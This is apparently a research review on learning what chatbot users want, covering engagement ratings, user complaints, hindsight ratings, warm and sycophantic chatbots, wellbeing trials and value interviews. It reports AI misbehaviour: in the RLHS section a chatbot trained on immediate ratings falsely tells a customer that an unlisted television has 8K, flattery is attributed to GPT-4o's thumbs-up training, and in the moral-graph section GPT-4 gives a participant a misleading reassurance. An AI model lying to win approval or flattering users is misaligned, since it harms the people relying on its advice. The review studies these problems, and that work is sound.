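Participants rated the tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm slightly higher overall than those in the chronological set, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated the algorithm's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological ones. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards participants' political opponents (0.24). Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm, so it looked like an improvement when measured by time alone.

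Chatbot developers can expect a similar gap between what people respond to and what they say they want, and can expect an overall average to hide it. For example, a chatbot that gets more thumbs-up in total may give worse relationship advice, one of the areas where Sharma and colleagues found the most disempowerment potential.

Other parts of the result are less likely to carry over. Twitter's algorithm chose among posts that other people had written, whereas a chatbot writes its own answer to a request. Someone who leaves Twitter after a minute was probably bored, but a chatbot user who leaves that quickly may have got what she needed. I also see no particular reason to expect a chatbot to become angrier, since GPT-4o became more agreeable and Meta's chatbot more cheerful.

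Votes on question-and-answer sites are a closer comparison, because people there vote on written answers. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.17 million answers from Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. Answers that got more votes than others to the same question tended to be more emotional and vivid, and very slightly less explicit in their reasoning. A chatbot trained on raw votes could therefore learn to be more emotional and vivid at the expense of explaining its reasoning.

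When Milli and colleagues re-ranked tweets by what participants said they wanted, anger and partisanship fell, but largely because tweets from the other political side disappeared. Hostility towards participants' political opponents stayed about the same. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to rank, so a larger pool might have included civil posts from the other side.

### The case for learning from users

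A great advantage of everyday feedback over paid ratings is that users know what they were trying to do, while paid raters often have to guess. A tenant may know that her landlord lives abroad and that her last letter went unanswered, so she can spot a useless answer that a paid rater would approve. A programmer finds out whether the code runs. Users also bring up problems that no developer thought to include in a test.

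In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend tried to measure how useful this information is. They had a language model plant four kinds of error in answers to 500 hard questions, such as swapping cause and effect or leaving out an essential detail, which produced 2,000 faulty answers. The same model wrote feedback explaining how to fix each error. A large and a small model then revised the answers, once with the feedback and once without. They repeated the test on 1,000 complaints from real conversations.

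They also had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compare the two revisions without seeing the feedback. The last column covers only the cases in which the revision made with feedback fixed the problem and the other did not:

| Test | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge preferred the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, large model | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Planted errors, small model | 49.2% | 80.8% | 80.9% |
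| Real complaints, large model | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real complaints, small model | 26% | 53% | 54% |

The paper's text gives lower figures for the small model on planted errors, 42.7% and 77.9%, but the gain is large either way. Feedback helped every time, but the AI judge often failed to detect the improvement. The judge did worst on the large model's revisions, probably because errors that a strong model can't find by itself are also hard for a similar model to judge. A developer that replaces users with AI judges may therefore lose the feedback that would help its models most.

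The results for planted errors are more convincing than those for real complaints. For real complaints, another AI model decided whether a revision had fixed the problem by checking it against the complaint, which favours a model that has read the complaint. Human checkers agreed with those decisions only a little more than chance (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for planted errors). Real users can also be wrong, whereas the model that planted the errors wrote the feedback on them. Some of the judge's apparent mistakes on real complaints may therefore have been reasonable choices of the better answer.

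Earlier findings were mixed. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024), the same team extracted more than 170,000 pieces of feedback from conversations and found that training on them helped. Liu and colleagues later had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that users had complained about, either with or without seeing the complaint, and trained small models on the rewrites. With complaints from one of the two collections, one model scored 6.86 on a test of short questions when the rewrites used the complaint, up from 6.38 when they didn't. On longer, harder questions, using the complaint lowered its score from 28.0 to 23.4, below its score of 26.0 before training.

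Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that AI judges made user feedback look worse than it was. This may explain part of the difference, since an AI judge also scored the tests that Liu and colleagues used. Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised answers but did not train any models, so they have not shown that training on complaints works. Some of the noise may also have come from the software used to detect feedback. When Liu and colleagues checked their software against human labels, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

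How much users say also matters. In a smaller test with planted errors, telling the large model only that its answer was wrong, as a thumbs-down does, raised the share it fixed from 86.3% to 89.7%. Saying what was wrong raised it to 92.8%, and the full explanation raised it to 95.6%. For the small model, the corresponding figures were 49.2%, 59.5%, 65.9% and 80.8%. A company that records the tenant's complaint only as a thumbs-down loses most of the information she gave.

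Before testing the real complaints, Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed those that would not apply to everyone asking the same question, which left 47.9% of them. For example, they would remove a complaint from a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. This makes sense for finding errors that affect everybody, but a developer who wants to know what users value should keep such messages, because wanting a vegan recipe may be better evidence of a person's values than spotting a mistake in one.

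## Later judgments and wellbeing over weeks

Most everyday feedback reaches a developer before the user has acted on the advice. The tenant can tell within seconds whether a letter looks convincing, but she may wait weeks to learn whether it gets her deposit back. If she talks to the chatbot every evening, any effect on her mood or friendships may take even longer to appear. Researchers capture these later effects by collecting hindsight ratings, which people give once they know how the advice turned out, or by measuring wellbeing repeatedly over several weeks.

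### Rating advice after the outcome

Someone who rates advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and the advice influences her prediction. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that training on immediate ratings therefore rewards a chatbot for making people too optimistic.

In one example, a customer wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Television A costs $1,860 and television C costs $1,438, and both have 8K resolution. Television B costs $1,010, but its listing doesn't give a resolution. Only the chatbot can see these details. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings says that B has 8K resolution, and the customer chooses it. A chatbot trained on hindsight ratings recommends C.

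An immediate rating reflects

expected value = Σ (probability the customer gives an outcome) × (value of that outcome).

Suppose a television with 8K is worth 1 to her and one without it is worth −1. If the chatbot admits that B's resolution is unlisted, she might put the chance of 8K at 30%, so B's expected value is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. If the chatbot says that B has 8K, she might put the chance at 95%, which raises the expected value to 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. But if B arrives without 8K, it is worth −1 to her whatever the chatbot said.

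Letting people suffer the real consequences of bad advice would be expensive and sometimes unethical, so Liang and colleagues simulated them. After the customer decides, a language model acting as a "world model" produces a likely outcome, such as whether the television has 8K, and the rater sees it before giving a rating. The world model doesn't use the chatbot's claims, so exaggerating can't improve the outcome.

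During training, a language model also played the customers and raters. The researchers scored each customer's choice by its utility, which was 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product without the required feature, and otherwise the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid. Buying C would score 1, and buying A would score 1,438/1,860 = 0.77. When they trained a small Llama model on immediate ratings, the simulated customers' satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but their average utility was −0.71. When they trained it on hindsight ratings, satisfaction was 0.41 and average utility was 0.18.

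The researchers then recruited 200 people, each of whom used one of two trained chatbots to make an imaginary purchase. Participants rated the service, and those who had bought something learned whether it met the requirement. They all rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product:

| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
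| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret (returned the product) | 64% | 23% |

Immediate ratings did not help in choosing between these chatbots. With about 100 people per group, the 0.05-point gap in immediate ratings could easily be due to chance, while the 1.06-point gap in hindsight ratings is more than five times its standard error. But the test suited hindsight ratings unusually well. The researchers told participants what to want, and whether a product met that requirement was a matter of fact. Nobody paid for a television or lived with one, and participants gave both ratings within a session of about five minutes.

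Simulated outcomes are useful only if the model that produces them is accurate. If a world model predicts that landlords always give in to legal threats, a chatbot can earn high ratings by writing threats. Liang and colleagues found that a much smaller world model still produced positive utility (0.12), but a landlord's reaction is harder to predict than a television's resolution. They also compared the simulated raters with real people, and the simulated choice matched the majority's in all ten scenarios. This is limited evidence, because ten matches would occur about 6% of the time even if the true rate of agreement were 75%.

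Hindsight ratings also provide little information about the options a person didn't take. Liang and colleagues report a failure in which a customer wanted a cheap dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained on hindsight ratings mentioned only a $950 model with these racks, although a $770 model also had them. The customer got what she asked for and had no reason to complain. Similarly, a tenant who recovers half her deposit may be pleased with the letter she sent, even if a better one would have recovered all of it.

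Luck is a smaller problem if developers have enough ratings. Suppose a good letter succeeds for 70% of tenants and a poor one for 50%, and tenants judge a letter only by whether it worked. If one tenant uses each letter, there is a 35% chance (0.7 × 0.5) that only the good one succeeds and a 15% chance (0.3 × 0.5) that only the poor one does. The ratings will favour the good letter in 70% of the cases where they differ, so averaging many ratings will identify the better letter. Averaging doesn't correct immediate ratings if one letter makes every tenant too hopeful.

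How long to wait depends on when the consequences arrive. Liang and colleagues give a limit on how much the consequences after N steps can change a comparison:

largest error = γ^(N+1) × (best reward − worst reward) / (1 − γ).

Here γ is how much a person values a reward one step later compared with the same reward now. If each step is a day and γ is 0.9, up to 31% of the possible difference remains unseen after ten days and 4% after 30. If γ is 0.99, 73% remains unseen after 30 days. A month may therefore be long enough to judge a purchase but too short to judge career advice.

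*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of real advice with 2,302 UK adults. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing a personal problem with GPT-4o, 75% reported following its advice, but the advice did not improve their wellbeing. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the researchers asked about wellbeing straight after the conversation and again two weeks later. Whether people follow advice is good evidence of whether they trust it, but only weak evidence of its quality. However, sensible advice about a job or an illness might take more than two weeks to improve anyone's life.

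### Warm and cold chatbots over four weeks

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people's early reactions to a friendly chatbot last. Kirk, who also led the PRISM project, and her colleagues made five versions of a Llama model by adding or subtracting different amounts of a "steering vector", a pattern in the model's internal activity. The warmest version joked, claimed to have feelings and acted as though it wanted a relationship with the user, while the coldest was formal and distant.

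The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one version for four weeks, with a conversation of five to ten minutes every weekday. They also assigned each person to discuss either emotional matters or UK policy, and to have a chatbot that either remembered earlier conversations or didn't. The table compares the two warmer versions with the two colder ones. The first four rows use scales from 0 to 100, and the last two use standard deviations (SD):

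| Outcome | Warmer minus colder | Over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 on average | Fell from +11 to +4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2, not significant | No significant change |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 | Grew |
| Mood after a conversation | +2.5 | Gains faded with the warmer versions |
| Emotional health | 0.00 SD | Measured at the start and end |
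| Social health | +0.04 SD, not significant | Measured at the start and end |

The first ratings of engagingness correctly put the warmer versions ahead but overstated their lead, which had shrunk to about a third of its original size after 20 sessions. Ratings of the warmer versions fell by 0.17 points per session, while those of the colder ones rose by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the change came from people growing to like the colder versions. This matters when a developer has to trade warmth against something else. If making a chatbot warmer also lowered its rating by six points for some other reason, the warmer version would be rated higher after one session but lower after 20.

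Helpfulness ratings were more stable. The warmer versions had no early advantage in helpfulness that later faded, which counts in favour of using ratings for practical tasks. But the participants were discussing their feelings or government policy, so the trial can't show how stable ratings are for programming or tax advice. Even between these two subjects there was a difference, as helpfulness ratings for emotional conversations fell by 0.28 points per session relative to political ones.

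People became more attached to the chatbots even as they found the warmer ones less engaging. Their sadness at the end of each week's conversations rose by an average of 1.9 points per week, and faster with warmer versions. Over the same period, they came to feel less understood by the chatbot. Participants who had used the warmer versions also scored 5.8 points higher on their intention to seek AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as "wanting" a chatbot becoming separate from "liking" it, a pattern that researchers associate with addiction.

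The researchers sorted participants into four groups by whether their liking and wanting of the chatbot were rising or falling, and classified 23% as wanting it more over time while liking it less. They estimate that for every 23 people who use a warmer version instead of a colder one, one more person will show this pattern. Random changes from week to week would put some people in each group, so the 23% is not an estimate of how many people became dependent.

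The second-warmest version was the most engaging and produced the most attachment, while the warmest put some people off. A developer that followed ratings of how engaging each version was would therefore stop short of extreme warmth but settle close to the level at which users became most attached. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already a little over halfway to that level.

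The trial was large, so its finding of no wellbeing benefit is fairly strong evidence that the warmer and colder versions differed little in their average effect. Emotional health combined questions about depression, anxiety, wellbeing and some aspects of loneliness, while social health covered loneliness and contact with others. For emotional health, the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.05 to 0.05 SD. An improvement of 0.05 SD would move a typical person from the 50th to the 52nd percentile, so the trial rules out all but a very small average difference between the versions. It does not rule out a larger effect of using any chatbot at all.

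The subject of conversation mattered slightly more. People who discussed emotional matters for a month finished with emotional health 0.06 SD lower than people who discussed policy. The first group's emotional health was about the same as that of 1,506 people in a separate study who had talked to the chatbot only once, which suggests that the emotional conversations failed to help rather than caused harm. However, the researchers had not randomly assigned people between the two studies.

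### Flattery and other relationships

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people in total. The studies compared a sycophantic chatbot, which actively supported the user's views, with a neutral one that offered several perspectives. Some also included a chatbot that challenged the user.

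In the first study, people considered emotional support much more important when it came from someone close to them than from an AI. Yet when 500 people in another study briefly tried all three chatbots, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to choose it because they felt it understood them best, not because its advice was more useful. A developer might therefore have built a chatbot for information if it had relied only on people's stated priorities, but a sycophantic one if it had relied only on their choices.

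The longest study followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about something unwise they had done or were considering, such as neglecting sleep. Users of the sycophantic chatbot found the conversations more helpful and felt better after them than users of the neutral one did. But they were less satisfied with their real social lives, scoring 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. They also came closer to preferring the chatbot's advice to that of friends and family.

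The helpfulness result limits what developers can conclude from the trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which people did not rate the warmer versions as more helpful even though they were also more sycophantic. Ibrahim and colleagues removed affirming language from the neutral chatbot and chose subjects where agreement could do harm, so their study was a harder test of whether flattery raises helpfulness ratings. It seems people can consistently call a chatbot helpful and still be wrong when it supports a bad plan.

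The effect on social satisfaction was small (0.20 SD), and Ibrahim and colleagues had listed the measure in advance as exploratory. They found no difference in how much time participants spent with other people, how understood they felt by those people, or their general mood. The study also compared two chatbots with each other, so the sycophantic one could have made people less satisfied, or the neutral one could have made them more satisfied. The finding is a good reason to run a longer trial, but it is too uncertain to show that flattering chatbots damage friendships.

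### A month with ChatGPT

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a trial in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* that none of these assignments significantly affected loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence on AI or problematic use.

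People who chose to use ChatGPT more had worse outcomes in every group. Heavy use may have harmed them, but people who were becoming lonelier may also have talked to it more. A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), reported that voice was associated with better wellbeing once the researchers adjusted for time spent. That adjustment compares people partly by how much they chose to use the chatbot, so the unadjusted result is a safer guide to the effect of voice.

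Phang and colleagues also analysed over three million ChatGPT conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a large share of the most emotional ones. Harm to such a small group may barely change the average. If a chatbot lowered the wellbeing of 5% of users by half a standard deviation and affected nobody else, the average would fall by only 0.025 SD, which is within the confidence interval that Kirk and colleagues found. Neither trial therefore shows that chatbots are harmless to the heaviest or most vulnerable users.

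Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, used the same 981 people to study whether talking to a chatbot changes whom people want to talk to. Participants said before and after the month whether they would choose AI, and separately whether they would choose a person, to discuss personal issues:

| Group | Would choose AI, before | Would choose AI, after |
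|---|---|---|
| Personal conversations | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Open-ended conversations | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Non-personal conversations | 20.2% | 19.0% |
| Everyone | 25.4% | 31.9% |

The share who would choose a person fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. Preferences for AI barely changed in the non-personal group, so the personal content of the conversations seems to have caused the shift. But the groups differed before the trial began, by more than chance would usually produce if the groups were about the same size. Dropout may explain this, since 2,539 people enrolled and the analysis kept only those who followed the instructions closely. Shi and colleagues adjusted for the difference in starting preferences, which helps, but the groups could also have differed in ways nobody measured.

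In two shorter experiments, Shi and colleagues asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a stranger, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. Among people assigned to the AI, those who had preferred it rated their conversations more highly than those who had preferred a stranger, although a language model scored the AI as equally empathetic towards both groups. Afterwards, 70.1% of people who had talked to the AI said they would choose AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger.

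These results make preference ratings harder to interpret. A paid rater who did not choose to talk to a chatbot may rate the same response lower than a willing user would. A company that measured preferences only after a month of use could conclude that its users had always wanted an AI confidant, when its own chatbot had helped create the demand. However, participants in these studies reported their own preferences, and nobody checked whom they later turned to.

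### Wellbeing as a target

Other studies have found effects on wellbeing, so the questionnaires can detect them. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested Flourish, an app designed to improve students' wellbeing. Students with the app reported more positive feelings than a control group, and their loneliness fell faster over the semester. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), researchers asked 625 people to give up AI assistants for either one day or 14 days. The longer break reduced loneliness and increased social interaction. However, participants knew how long they were abstaining, so they may have expected to feel better or made a special effort to see friends.

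The participants in that study had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, which suggests that access was worth no more than that to them. If they went back to it afterwards despite being less lonely without it, an economist who trusts choices would infer that AI was worth having, but a researcher who relies on wellbeing measures might advise them to use it less.

Small effects limit how much a developer can learn from wellbeing measures. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two chatbots, a simple trial needs roughly

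people in each group = 15.7 / (difference in SD)².

Detecting a difference in wellbeing of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 390 people per group, and detecting one of 0.05 takes about 6,300. Adjusting for people's starting scores reduces these numbers, but a developer that wants to compare dozens of versions would still need a very large sample. Jobs, illness, relationships and the time of year also affect wellbeing. Random assignment balances these factors across groups on average, but it doesn't remove the variation they cause. Someone who feels worse after a month usually can't tell whether the chatbot was responsible.

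Wellbeing measures are also self-reported. Someone who has spent a month with a cheerful chatbot may describe the same life more cheerfully. Behaviour can provide a check, so Kirk and colleagues let participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. Participants had reported more attachment to the warmer versions in questionnaires, but the proportion who said goodbye did not differ significantly between the warmer and colder versions as groups. People may say goodbye only to be polite, so neither measure is clearly the right one.

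People also adapt to changes in their lives. If a chatbot helps someone with poor eyesight manage her own letters, her life satisfaction may rise for a few months and then return to its usual level, even though she would hate to lose her independence again. A questionnaire after a year would not show the benefit. But adaptation isn't always complete. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026) cites a 2004 study in which people who lost their jobs did not fully return to their former life satisfaction even after finding work.

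A more basic objection is that people value things other than feeling well. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted while they floated in a tank. He thought most people would refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do things, not just feel as if they had. The tenant may want to know that her case is weak, even if the news spoils her week and changes nothing. A chatbot that hid this might score better on every wellbeing measure while denying her something she cares about.

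Defenders of wellbeing measures can reply that the measures don't have to cover everything a person values. Depression and loneliness are bad for almost anyone, and a company doesn't need to define a good life to worry if its product causes them. This reply is convincing when a developer uses wellbeing as a check for harm, but weaker when a developer trains a chatbot to raise the scores, because the chatbot could learn to lower people's expectations or discourage them from taking on anything difficult. Someone who gives up a demanding degree, for example, may be less anxious a month later but regret the decision for decades.

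### Early signals as substitutes for late ones

Medical researchers have a similar problem when a drug may take years to save lives. They often use a surrogate outcome, an early measurement that stands in for a later one. In the 1980s, doctors gave many heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with more irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. A large trial then showed that some of the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats but increased deaths.

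In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out what a perfect surrogate requires. Applied to chatbots, the condition is

P(later wellbeing | early rating, chatbot version) = P(later wellbeing | early rating).

Once a researcher knows how someone rated a chatbot, knowing which version that person used should not improve the prediction of their later wellbeing. This condition fails if one version affects wellbeing in a way the rating doesn't capture, for example by keeping the person up late. A correlation between ratings and wellbeing is not enough, because happier people may give higher ratings.

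In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people initially rated the warmer versions of a chatbot 11 points more engaging, but the difference in emotional health after a month was 0.00 SD, and the confidence interval excluded anything above 0.05. Suppose a developer had found that users who rate a chatbot ten points more engaging tend to have wellbeing 0.1 SD higher a month later. If it used engagingness as a surrogate for wellbeing, it would have expected the warmer versions to produce a gain of 0.11 SD. Initial ratings were even more misleading for emotional conversations. People initially rated the chatbot 3.9 points more likeable in those conversations than in political ones, but finished the month with slightly worse emotional health.

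These are only two comparisons from one trial, and other early signals may work better. A developer could test them by measuring early signals and later wellbeing for many versions of a model, then checking whether the versions that gained most on an early signal also gained most on wellbeing. This is more informative than comparing users of a single version. The developer could also combine several early signals, such as helpfulness, time spent and whether people meant to stay as long as they did.

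Even a surrogate that passes this test can fail once a developer trains on it. Among chatbots that nobody has trained to seek approval, the more helpful ones might get more thumbs-up and also leave people better off. Training on thumbs-up can then favour flattery, which raises approval without leaving people better off, as probably happened with GPT-4o. The developer would have to measure later wellbeing again for the newly trained model, because the earlier link between approval and wellbeing came from chatbots that got approval by being helpful.

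## Interviews about values

Interviewers can ask users what they wanted from a chatbot, which a wellbeing questionnaire can't show even when it finds that one chatbot leaves its users lonelier than another. Suppose a tenant gave a high rating to a stern letter that a chatbot wrote to her landlord. In an interview, she might explain that she liked it because it sounded like a lawyer, and that she would want a gentler one if she still lived in the flat. She might have taken "helpful" to mean "likely to scare him". She might also mention that she needs a reference from this landlord, which the designers of the rating form hadn't considered. Her rating doesn't include any of this information, though her explanations may be inaccurate.

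### Who should get a kidney

*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 Americans about which patient should get a kidney, the kind of decision that people made repeatedly in the experiments on consistency. The researchers asked participants to imagine helping a hospital committee write its rules, and to name the facts about a patient that should and shouldn't count. Each participant then chose between two patients in three cases and explained why. The researchers built the first case around facts that the participant considered relevant, and picked the other two because people in an earlier study had often changed their answers to them.

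Participants who agreed that a fact mattered often disagreed about why. Some considered years on the waiting list because a long wait made the transplant more urgent, others because the patient had suffered longer, and others because they thought it was fair to serve people in order. These participants might all make the same choices today but disagree if a new treatment made dialysis painless, because only some of them considered the wait for the suffering it involved.

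While explaining their reasoning, four of the 20 interviewees changed their minds about whether a fact mattered. One first said that the hours a patient could work after the transplant should be irrelevant, then used them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Keswani and colleagues see such changes as part of learning what one thinks. Asking people to justify an opinion may also make them suspect that it was wrong.

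Many AI models of these decisions give each patient a score,

score = Σ (weight × fact),

and choose the patient with the higher one. Ten participants used thresholds or other rules that this formula cannot represent. For example, some cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. Another participant compared years of life gained first, and looked at dependents only if the two patients were close.

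Suppose someone thinks that having a dependent is worth four years of waiting, and that further dependents add nothing. The formula has to value every dependent equally, so it might settle on two years each. It will then make two kinds of mistake:

| Choice | What she would do | What the model would do |
|---|---|---|
| One dependent, or none and three more years of waiting | Choose the patient with a dependent (4 > 3) | Choose the other patient (2 < 3) |
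| Two dependents, or one and one more year of waiting | Choose the patient who waited longer (0 < 1) | Choose the patient with two dependents (2 > 1) |

The formula cannot represent her rule, so more data would not help. A more flexible model could learn the rule from enough choices, but she can state it in one sentence.

Twenty interviews can show that such rules exist, but not how common they are. Participants were much better at explaining particular choices than at describing their general method. When the interviewers showed them five decision strategies, many said they had weighed the facts against one another, but could rank the weights only roughly. Many also confused the method they had used with the policy they would recommend.

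### When a model asks the questions

People can forget exceptions when they describe what they want, and a good question can remind them. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) tested a method called generative active task elicitation (GATE), in which GPT-4 questioned people for five minutes about one of three subjects: which online articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. GPT-4 asked open questions or yes-or-no questions, or made up examples for people to judge. Comparison groups wrote a paragraph about what they wanted or, for articles only, labelled existing examples. The study had 388 participants, with 20 to 30 for each combination of method and subject.

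Participants then judged new cases, and GPT-4 used what they had told it to estimate how likely they were to say yes. Its score was the probability it gave to the person's actual answer. For example, if it estimated a 0.8 probability of a yes and the person said no, it scored 0.2.

GATE beat the written paragraphs in six of ten comparisons, and in seven of ten when the scoring also rewarded getting information quickly. Yes-or-no questions did better than paragraphs in every subject, although the difference for moral reasoning could be due to chance. People found GATE no more demanding than writing, and often less demanding. GATE's advantage is modest, but GPT-4 is now an old model, and current ones may ask better questions.

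For email addresses, the paragraphs were slightly worse than no information. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". An interviewer would probably have discovered this exception by offering a university address as an example.

Li and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4's questions had changed people's preferences. They compared people's judgments with those of the paragraph writers and found no sign of a change. But with so few paragraph writers per subject, even a 20-point difference on a single question could be due to chance, so the check could easily have missed smaller effects.

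The study treats people's judgments of new cases as the correct answers. It therefore shows that a short interview can help predict ratings, but can't show that interviews are better evidence of values than ratings.

### From interviews to a moral graph

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) set out to collect values rather than predict ratings. They define values as criteria that people use in making choices and that are "not merely instrumental". For example, someone choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend may want it to be open, which is only a practical requirement, and to suit an intimate conversation, which expresses a value.

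They tested their process, Moral Graph Elicitation, on 500 people chosen to represent the US by age, sex and political affiliation:

1. The participant picks one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot. A Christian girl asks whether to have an abortion, a parent asks how to handle a son who won't do his homework, or someone asks what weapons the January 6 rioters used.
2. GPT-4 interviews the participant about what the chatbot should consider. If the participant answers with a slogan, GPT-4 asks about a choice they have made themselves, or about someone they admire, and what that person would pay attention to.
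3. GPT-4 turns the answers into a "values card", which has a title and a list of things to pay attention to. The participant can ask for changes. If someone else has already produced an equivalent card, the software offers that one instead.
4. GPT-4 writes stories in which a fictional person moves from one value to another, such as from inspiring discipline in a child to igniting curiosity. Participants say whether the person became wiser.
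5. If most of them say yes, the software draws an arrow from the old value to the new one for that context, such as advising someone in distress. The cards and arrows make up the moral graph.
6. An algorithm called PageRank, originally designed for web pages, ranks the values in each context. An arrow counts for more when it comes from a value that is itself highly ranked.

The median participant took 15 minutes, and the resulting graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. Klingefjord and colleagues judged the graph by whether it was detailed enough to guide behaviour, applied to new situations, improved as more people took part, resisted manipulation, seemed legitimate to the people affected, and was open to inspection.

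The evidence is strongest for legitimacy. Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought their value had ended up in a fair place. In the team's first report, the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, 71% said the process had clarified their thinking. However, people can be happy with a process even if it records their values inaccurately.

The evidence on new situations is weaker. Participants approved values from other people's scenarios about as often as values from their own (38.3% and 38.2% of the time). But the software had first selected values similar to the participant's own, so they were less likely to see unsuitable ones.

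To show that the graph improves with more participants, the researchers followed a value called "Informed Autonomy". It was the most common value among people who said they had considered or had an abortion. As more votes came in, it rose in the PageRank ranking but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. The researchers interpret this as expertise rising to the top. However, this is only one value, and it came up in about 13 of 60 conversations (22%). People who oppose abortion may also disagree that considering one makes somebody an expert.

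The arrows depend heavily on GPT-4's writing. GPT-4 was instructed to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants may have been agreeing with a persuasive story. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the result. A simple check would be to have it write an equally persuasive story for the opposite change. If most people approved of that change too, the original arrow would mean little.

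One transcript in the paper shows more direct pressure. A participant called abortion murder, and GPT-4 eventually offered her a "Religious Adherence" card, under which ChatGPT would help users follow their religious beliefs. She accepted it for Christians, but objected that encouraging people to follow other religions would violate her own. GPT-4 told her that the card would not guide conversations with all users, and asked whether she was satisfied. She said no. It repeated the reassurance and asked again, and she replied, "Yes but only with fellow Christians." GPT-4 then thanked her for submitting her value but did not add her condition to the card.

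The reassurance was misleading, because the team wanted to train one model for people of all political views. The interview revealed a kind of condition that ratings miss, but the process then discarded it. Klingefjord and colleagues present the same conversation as a success because it moved from a slogan to a personal value. The participant might reply that "don't kill" was already her value and that the researchers' definition excluded it.

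Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model on the graph to future work. In a funding proposal, *Wise AI*, Klingefjord planned to fine-tune a model on synthetic data generated according to the same theories. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *WiseLLama-8B*, released in 2024, is a small Llama model trained on synthetic conversations about values. The institute's description of the training data does not mention the participants' graph, so it remains unclear whether training on the graph would produce a better chatbot.

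### Whether interviews predict later answers

If an interview captures something lasting about a person, it should help predict what that person says elsewhere. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tested this with 1,052 US adults in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI voice interviewer spent about two hours asking each person about their life and their views on society, using a script that other researchers had written. Participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes and behaviour, and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later, they repeated the survey and games but not the interview.

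The researchers gave each transcript to a language model and told it to answer the survey as that person would. Accuracy is the share of questions on which the model picked the person's actual answer. The last column shows how far each method got from always guessing the most common answer (0%) to matching people's own consistency (100%):

| Source of the prediction | Accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
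|---|---|---|
| The most common answer | 59.3% | 0% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% | 50% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

These results come from a revised version of the paper that uses Claude Opus 5.5. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) cites a better-known figure from the earlier work, which found that the simulations were 85% as accurate as people's own repeated answers. The equivalent figure is now 69.4/79.5 = 87%. Always guessing the most common answer would score 59.3/79.5 = 75% on the same scale without any information about the person, so the 50% in the table gives a better idea of how much the interview adds.

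Two-hour interviews predicted people's survey answers no better than their answers to the rest of the survey did. Combining the two sources raised accuracy by about three points, so they contained partly different information. Interviews worked better for questions about background, work and religion, while survey answers worked better for attitudes. Much of each interview was unnecessary for these predictions, since accuracy fell only to 67.1% when the researchers removed a random 80% of the transcript.

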